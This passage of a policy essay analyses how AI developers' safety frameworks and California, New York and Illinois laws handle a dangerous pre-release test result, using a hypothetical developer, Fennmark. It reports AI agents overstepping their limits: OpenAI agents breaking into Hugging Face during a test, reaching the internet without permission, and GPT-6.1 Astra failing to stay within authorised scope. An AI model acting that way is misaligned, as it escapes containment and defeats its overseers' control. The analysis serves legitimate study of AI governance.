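No row covers the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards. In that case, the commercial pressure to launch is greatest and, by Anthropic's own argument, pausing alone does the least good. Fennmark is in this position if its rival launched without a filter.

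A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the original policy read as an unconditional promise. The commenter argues that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only if others adopted equivalent policies, it could have written that, and so considers the change "massive". The commenter also distinguishes two complaints about the old policy. One is that it was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, which the commenter denies. The other is that Anthropic might change those conditions, which clear drafting cannot prevent and which Anthropic later did.

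Anthropic has since made the finding that the policy treats as most serious. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company said in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a document judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing was about a trend and the document was about one model. Even when a model does meet the threshold, the current policy requires a delay only in the first two situations in the table.

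Three weeks later, Anthropic nevertheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* adds that the company will review this delay in January and extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. In February, the newsletter Transformer had headlined its article on the rewrite "The end of voluntary pauses". The headline was wrong about pauses, although it was right about the pledge. But Anthropic chose the date, the length and the test for ending this pause, and rivals and customers have no promise to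 hold it to.

### Amending the rule

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

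Some amendments came close to when the old wording would have mattered. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the dangers in question came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which few insiders could bring about by theft. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic had admitted, among other lapses, that it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the deadline to six months, saying that short intervals led to rushed and worse tests.

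Both explanations are plausible. The three-day lapse was trivial, and few companies would have volunteered it. Still, in each case Anthropic relaxed its rule when the rule was in tension with its conduct. Outsiders have little besides the company's own reasons to judge whether it was fixing a flawed rule or backing away from a commitment.

Other amendments made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.

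### OpenAI's advisers and decision-makers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Management makes the final decision, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. The board can reverse that decision, but management does not need the board's consent beforehand.

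Fennmark's model would probably count as High, since it attacks reasonably well-defended networks without help. Its leaky filter would then have to improve before launch, but it is hard to tell by how much. A commentator in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. Management decides what "sufficiently minimised" means after hearing its advisers.

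Management also organises the staff who produce the evidence. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, nothing outside the company guarantees that such a team will exist when the next result comes in.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a stricter process. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" lets the company choose which determinations receive this review and oversight.

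Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the 2025 version also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A model that would have been a problem under the framework for that reason in March 2025 no longer was in May.

### When a rival releases first

The 2025 version also contains a clause for the situation that Fennmark faces. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the company may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

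So OpenAI's text lets it relax its requirements, but not simply because a rival has launched. If Fennmark had adopted the same clause, its chief executive would have to find out in ten days how good the rival's protections are. Fennmark could not use the clause if the rival had a working filter. If the rival had none, Fennmark could perhaps launch with its leaky filter and without the identity check, provided that it said so publicly. The requirement to make a public statement does most to discourage abuse, because rivals and journalists can contradict it, while the other conditions depend on OpenAI's assessment of itself.

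The clause has a less obvious weakness. If two companies both have one, each can relax its standards to slightly above the other's, then relax them again when the other follows. Requiring each company to stay above its rival slows this decline but sets no minimum.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In late summer 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to two models in quick succession. It released one and held back the other.

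On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Given suitable tools and access, the model could discover previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. OpenAI had never classified a model at that level before. On 3 September it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days. According to Axios, OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

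The framework did not forbid this, because a Critical rating calls for safeguards and does not rule out deployment. If the safeguards work, OpenAI answered the result, in the terms used earlier, and did not override it. It is harder to say whether OpenAI did what the framework required during development. In 2025 it had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August it suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI alone decided whether a partial pause of a few weeks was the promised halt and whether the new safeguards met a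 Critical standard, and it settled both questions in time for a September launch.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November post, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

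The two results required different remedies, which may partly explain why OpenAI made different decisions. A company can restrict access to a dangerous skill by refusing certain requests and checking who is asking. Filtering requests does little about a model that exceeds its instructions, since the customer may have asked for something harmless. OpenAI could therefore sell the first model with restrictions on its use, while the second model itself needed more work.

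OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that an internal result can stop a commercially important launch without a regulator's order. But the circumstances were unusual. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny when it made the decision. A company with a clean recent record might more easily explain away the same result. OpenAI can also still release the model whenever it judges it ready.

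### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, likewise sets out capability levels at which models could pose severe risks without further protections. In the 2025 versions, Google DeepMind committed to making a model that had reached such a level generally available only after an internal governance body had found the safety case adequate. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

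An analysis in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version's section on governance "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. It also welcomes stronger security requirements and a new set of capability levels for the company to track. Google DeepMind has revised its framework less often than Anthropic has revised its policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026.

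Under a cyber threshold defined by "additional expected harm", Fennmark's management might not need an exception. It could argue that a second model with the same skills adds little harm once the first is on sale, so its own model never reached the threshold. OpenAI's clause on rivals at least requires the company to announce what it is doing.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
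| Who judges the result | Internal experts, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Internal staff |
| Who decides on release | The same two executives, plus board and Trust if marginal risk is central | Management, which the board can reverse | An internal governance body |
| Who amends the rule | The board, after consulting the Trust | The company | The company |
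| What the company publishes | Redacted Risk Reports, model documentation, a log of policy changes | Model documentation, safety posts, the framework | Model documentation, the framework |
| Who outside can veto a release | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

### Promises that companies made together

Joint promises could in principle solve the problem Anthropic cites as its reason for the February rewrite, because each company would hold back on the understanding that the others would too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to publish a framework. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

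The Seoul text sets no penalty for a breach. It relies on internal accountability and public transparency, and it appoints nobody to judge whether a company has complied. Each signatory also sets its own thresholds, so a company can comply by setting them high. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published policy, counted while Anthropic's May 2025 version was still in force. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one months after the February 2025 deadline, and none of them faced a formal penalty. Anthropic now says it cannot commit alone to the protections it recommends, which is in tension with the Seoul promise for the extreme case. A defender could reply that the commitment only ever applied to thresholds each company chose for itself.

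The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described its contents as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its models and systems. A signatory that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That displeasure may matter a good deal to a company that sells to the government, but the pressure depends on one politician's attention.

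### How well companies have kept such promises

The most direct measurement concerns an earlier set of promises, the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

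A zero in that study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which is weaker than finding a breach. Companies have reasons to stay quiet about security, so the lowest scores probably exaggerate the failure. The method can also overstate compliance, because a company can raise its score by describing good practices that it does not follow. The figures are more than a year old and do not cover promises about holding back a release, which matter most here. A company has to act on those promises only when a result is bad, and outsiders often do not learn of bad results.

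Companies also judge whether they have met their own goals. On its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page, Anthropic reports that in October 2026 it completed a goal due by January 2027. The goal was to build an internal method that matched or beat all the participants in its reward programme for outsiders at breaking through its biological-weapons filters. To its credit, Anthropic set a goal specific enough to fail, but it also chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the goal met itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that at several points Anthropic concedes versions of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

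### The commitment problem

A company's promise to hold back a dangerous model matters most when the company would prefer to release it. The same company judges whether the promise applies, can amend it, and bears the losses from keeping it. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a party would benefit if others could rely on its promise but will later have reason to break it.

A small calculation with invented figures shows why the power to amend matters so much. Suppose that waiting two months would cost Fennmark $40 million, and that openly breaking its cyber clause would cost $60 million in lost trust. Management would wait. Now suppose that the board can first raise the threshold, with a reasoned explanation, and that this costs only $15 million in trust. The cheapest course is to amend the rule and launch. If *c* is the cost of waiting, *b* the cost of an open breach and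 *a* the cost of an amendment, a company that looks only at its own costs keeps the promise when

*c* < min(*a*, *b*).

A rival's launch raises *c*, because customers who leave in those two months may not come back. It may also lower *a*, because the developer can cite the launch as its explanation. The promise is therefore weakest when competition is strongest. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in November suggest that managers care about more than their own costs, but an outsider cannot know beforehand how much.

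OpenAI and Anthropic describe the problem in similar terms. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, the company said that it had accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing training, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind, but it does not say how anyone would enforce them. It suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments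 are good enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes principles for legislation.

### What can be said for flexibility

A company that could never change its rules would sometimes be bound to bad ones. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to act autonomously. By October 2024 the company had concluded that this level did not warrant them, and it made reaching it a reason for further tests instead. Keeping the original rule would have imposed a burden without reducing any danger. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, because fixed tests could exaggerate old risks and miss new ones that nobody had thought of when the tests were written.

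Flexibility can also let developers tighten a rule at short notice. After the July break-in, OpenAI cut off live internet access for the systems on which it trains its most advanced models, without waiting for legislation. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of a certain advanced kind. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still writing the rules.

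Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is harder to assess. It is valid if the rival is careless and customers of the company that pauses do switch to that rival. But every company in the race, including the rival, can sincerely make the same argument while the overall level of protection falls.

These points support changing rules when the evidence changes, but they do not show that the people who want to launch should decide when it has. A company could keep its freedom to revise tests while giving someone else the power to approve a lower threshold, just as only Congress could exempt the Tellico Dam. It could also publish any relaxation some months before the change takes effect. Of the three companies' arrangements, Anthropic's requirement that the Trust approve arguments from marginal risk comes closest to an independent check on exceptions, although the board need only consult the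 Trust before removing that requirement.

A law can allow others to enforce some of a company's promises. Anthropic states in its policy that it meets statutory requirements, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that applies relevant parts of its approach to California's law and the European Union's code of practice, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. A regulator may therefore find that either company's best-known promises are not in the document that the law covers.

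## State laws that hold a developer to its own safety framework

California, New York and Illinois each have a law that lets the state penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. The three laws share a core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Under these laws, Fennmark risks a legal penalty as well as a loss of trust if it breaks its promise, but it still writes the promise and can rewrite it.

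### What the laws require

Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a large frontier developer's framework must describe its approach to ten topics. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies in response to its tests, and how it reviews those tests and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. New York and Illinois adopted the list almost word for word. All three states use the same cutoffs of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so Fennmark is large enough to be covered by each law. New York's law does not cover companies that only host Fennmark's model or build products on it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

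The table's New York column is based on the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). The Illinois column is based on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary of the signed act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
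| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Who can sue over a breach of the framework | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
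| Power to block a release over a test result | None | None | None |

The compulsory framework covers only *catastrophic risk*. All three laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

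Fennmark's threshold concerns a model that can break into one reasonably well defended company network. Its lawyers might argue that such a break-in would rarely cost a billion dollars, so the cyber clause is voluntary and the law doesn't enforce it. They might add that customers would be directing the attacks. The attorney general could answer that Fennmark's own test measures attacks without human help, and that a model able to attack one network can attack thousands. The rival's launch would help Fennmark less than it might expect, because the definition excludes dangerous information that is already public only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model.

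### Launching under the old rule or a new one

If Fennmark launches on day ten while version 4 of its framework still applies, it breaks a rule that SB 53 requires it to follow, and the attorney general can sue. The statute has a good-faith exception for misleading statements, but not for failing to follow the framework.

By launch, Fennmark must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results, so outsiders should learn that the model crossed the threshold. The company may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. It can publish the report when it releases the model, which leaves nobody time to object before the launch.

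From 2028, the same launch could breach all three laws, with penalties of up to $3 million in total if it were a first violation in each state. None of the statutes specifies how to count violations, so an attorney general might treat the launch and a misleading report about it as two violations. Waiting two months would cost Fennmark $40 million in the earlier calculation.

The board could avoid even that penalty by raising the threshold to seven in ten on day nine. All three laws require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They don't require advance notice or the state's consent, and they set no standard for the justification. Fennmark could therefore adopt version 5 on day nine, launch on day ten and publish the new text on day 39. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it requires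 the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

An attorney general could still argue that Fennmark had to comply with the framework on its website, which was version 4 on day ten. Fennmark would reply that the 30-day period would have little purpose if a change took effect only on publication. The statutes do not settle which version applied.

The ban on materially false statements limits what the board can write in its justification. If Fennmark loosened its threshold because of the rival's launch, it cannot claim that new research showed the old one was too strict. But it can truthfully say that a comparable model is already on sale, and the laws don't require a better reason.

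Other ways around the framework carry more legal risk. A preview for a hundred thousand customers counts as deployment under all three statutes, so Fennmark would owe a transparency report. Whether the preview broke the framework would still depend on what "publicly" means in the company's own rule. If Fennmark repeated the test until the model passed and reported only the final run, it would risk a penalty for misleading the public about its compliance. The laws are better at punishing concealment than at preventing a company from openly adopting a weak rule.

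### What the states can block

Each of the three laws provides a civil penalty for a breach of the framework, but none provides for an order to withdraw the model. SB 53 provides for court orders only to protect employees against retaliation. A state might obtain an order under some other law. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, he relied on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

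New York and Illinois do forbid deployment in one situation. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The statement's required contents do not include test results, so Fennmark could complete it correctly with a model that succeeds in six attacks out of ten.

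New York's filing goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also write regulations to implement the Act. Judging by the statute, the office might require developers to send it their frameworks or publish more information, which could help it notice Fennmark's change of threshold. That rulemaking power probably doesn't let the office set its own threshold or hold back a model.

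California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract required Fennmark to deliver its model before the safeguards were ready, the company could argue that the law did not apply to that delivery.

### The ban that two legislatures passed

Lawmakers in California and New York had earlier voted for stronger bills. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He instead set up a working group and stressed the importance of getting the regulation right, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).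 The legislature cited the group's principles when it passed SB 53 the following year. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed.

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored how people would use a model is more relevant to the ban's disappearance than his objection to which models it covered. A ban based on unreasonable risk requires somebody to judge the risk in a particular use, whereas under SB 53 they need only judge whether the company followed its own document. He also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence about smaller ones. That cannot explain why the ban disappeared, because SB 53 also applies only to very large models and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenues.

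New York's ban got further. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text that the legislature first passed, which barred large developers from deploying any frontier model whose release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model acting criminally without meaningful human intervention. Developers also had to install appropriate safeguards and record their test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

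Under that text, changing the framework on day nine would not have protected Fennmark. The attorney general would have had to show that the launch itself created an unreasonable risk, and could have used the company's evaluation result and its engineers' request for two more months as evidence. If a human attacker caused the harm, it counted only if the developer had contributed substantially to it, could have foreseen it and could reasonably have prevented it. Fennmark would have struggled to explain why it had not repaired a leaky filter it knew how to fix. Its best argument would again have been that a rival's model was already on sale.

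The first text also defined deployment more broadly. It included a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing, so the ban could have applied to Fennmark's internal deployment too.

Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban by agreement with the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and that Hochul signed it in December after negotiating an amendment for lawmakers to pass in the new year. The amendment replaced the whole article with a new one, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares with SB 53. The new article also omits the injunction and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former level.

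There was a good reason to drop the ban. "Unreasonable risk" has no numerical definition, so even a careful developer could not have been sure in advance that an attorney general would agree with its judgment. A threshold such as "three attempts in ten" is much easier to apply. But New York could have kept both rules, using the company's threshold in ordinary cases and the ban when a company set its threshold absurdly high, a case the amended Act does not address.

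### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

A company's own rules are easy to apply only if the company writes them clearly. The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned this problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" for cyber capability. The group claimed that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore called for special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging work, and it believed OpenAI had not put them in place.

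OpenAI denied any violation and called the framework's wording ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the rule did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful rule before the release.

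OpenAI's reading may be correct, but OpenAI announced it in the same document as the model, after it knew the result and which reading would allow the launch. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification if the reading changed the rule, but nothing more if it only clarified the rule. Fennmark could likewise "clarify" that its three-in-ten threshold had always referred to attacks that finish within an hour.

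In May, OpenAI published its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, and in September the Midas Project made a new complaint based on that document. Under the framework, OpenAI is to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then gives each danger a risk tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the documentation for three releases included no tiers: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations.

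OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had tested these models under the older framework and published the results. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those results cannot substitute for one.

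The September complaint looks stronger than the February one because it depends less on interpretation. If OpenAI assigned the tiers internally, SB 53 required it to summarise the results in its transparency reports. If it did not assign them, it seems to have skipped a step in its own framework. OpenAI's best reply would be that its published evaluations gave the same information under different headings, which is plausible for cyber capability but much less so for loss of control. Even if the Midas Project is right about the missing assessments, that does not establish that any of the models was too dangerous to release.

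No official finding on either complaint was public by mid-November 2026. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Three proven violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million in penalties, and SB 53 does not raise the maximum for a repeat offender.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which had fallen outside the law's disclosure rules. It would also add stronger cybersecurity, but it would not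 legally bar a developer from releasing a model after a bad test result.

### What an auditor adds

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the governor's signature, gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

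The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. In Fennmark's case, a competent auditor would notice that the chief executive can overrule all of these staff. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

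The engrossed text penalises a developer that fails to commission an audit, but sets no separate penalty for an unfavourable one. Similarly, New York City's hiring-tool law lets an employer keep using a tool after publishing a poor ratio for it. The Illinois audit can have more effect because the developer must also legally follow its own framework. If an auditor finds that Fennmark launched in breach of version 4, the report gives the attorney general much of the evidence for a penalty. The attorney general still has to decide to sue, and a court can then impose a penalty without ordering the model's withdrawal.

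An audit would do less about the change on day nine. The auditor checks whether Fennmark followed the framework it had, so if version 5 was validly in force, the launch complied. The reports are also yearly, so after a launch in February 2028, the next one might not arrive until January 2029, by which time attackers would have had eleven months with the model.

An earlier print of New York's RAISE Act, also published by the New York State Senate, combined a yearly audit of this kind with the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. The version the legislature passed had no audit requirement. Illinois later adopted one in very similar words, but without the ban. With both provisions in force, an auditor's finding that safeguards were inadequate could have supported a request for an injunction.

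Two California bills from 2025 address who should do the checking. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI models. In an early version, certification would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries. A developer that failed the assessment would have missed out on that help, but developers could choose whether to seek certification. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could make it harder for Fennmark to hire an incompetent or compliant auditor. Neither bill would have required Fennmark to hold back its model after a bad result.

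### Is transparency enough for now?

California's legislature argued in the findings at the start of SB 53 that reporting lets the government follow a fast-moving technology, builds public trust and rewards good practice, without burdening smaller companies. It also observed that developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but were not all reporting consistently. On this view, lawmakers who don't yet know where to set a cyber threshold are better off making companies disclose theirs than guessing, because a legislature that fixes the number too early may have to keep a bad one for years.

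The Midas Project's complaints support part of this defence. A small non-profit could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises because both the framework and the model documentation were public. SB 53 let the group allege a violation that a public official can pursue, whereas without the law it could have accused OpenAI only of inconsistency. Disclosure can also inform later legislation, and from 2028 New York's office must use its yearly reports to recommend any changes to the Act that it considers necessary.

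But penalizing companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI would have avoided the September complaint if its framework had not mentioned tiers. A cautious lawyer could advise Fennmark to replace "three attempts in ten" with "a level of capability that management considers concerning", which is almost impossible to breach. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" may discourage this, though it sets no minimum level of safety. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it, and may change it as needed.

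The legislature acknowledged in its findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", so it did not treat disclosure as sufficient. Fennmark's management is proposing not to take that care. Mandatory transparency is a reasonable way to learn which thresholds work, and uncertainty about them was a good reason not to write one into law in 2025, but a poor reason to let a company relax its own threshold overnight. If the three laws required developers to publish a change 30 days before it took effect, the states would still not have to choose a threshold. Fennmark's version 5 would then apply from day 39, when its engineers would have had about half of the two months they asked for.

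## How a disregarded result comes to light

An attorney general can penalise Fennmark for breaking its framework only after learning that it did so. To show that management disregarded the test, outsiders have to establish four facts:

1. The result existed. Somebody ran the test, and the model succeeded in six attempts out of ten.
2. The people who approved the launch knew the result beforehand. If the score reached the chief executive on day eleven, that proves bad communication and perhaps nothing worse.
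3. A particular rule applied on the day of the launch, either version 4 of the framework or version 5.
4. The model on sale is the one Fennmark tested, with the same weights, tools and filter.

Outside testing helps little with the first three and less than one might expect with the fourth. Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account repeats Fennmark's test on the public model and counts five successes in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would produce exactly that count about 20 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 30 per cent about 10 per cent of the time. The count therefore favours the more dangerous version by only two to one. Fifty successes in a hundred attempts would favour it by almost 800 to one, but Fennmark may well block an account that attempts a hundred attacks. The researcher also can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is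 weaker or because a filter happened to work. A hash of the weights would show whether they had changed, but only someone with access to the weights can compute it.

### Three incidents from the summer of 2026

The best evidence on how fast outsiders learn of trouble inside a developer comes from cases where AI agents escaped the environments in which companies were training or testing them. These were containment failures, and nobody has shown that managers ignored a test result in any of them.

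The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to the break-in on 20 July, and it announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI published a full report on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs the same day. An OpenAI team had seen an earlier sign in late May, when an agent reached the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant such activity was.

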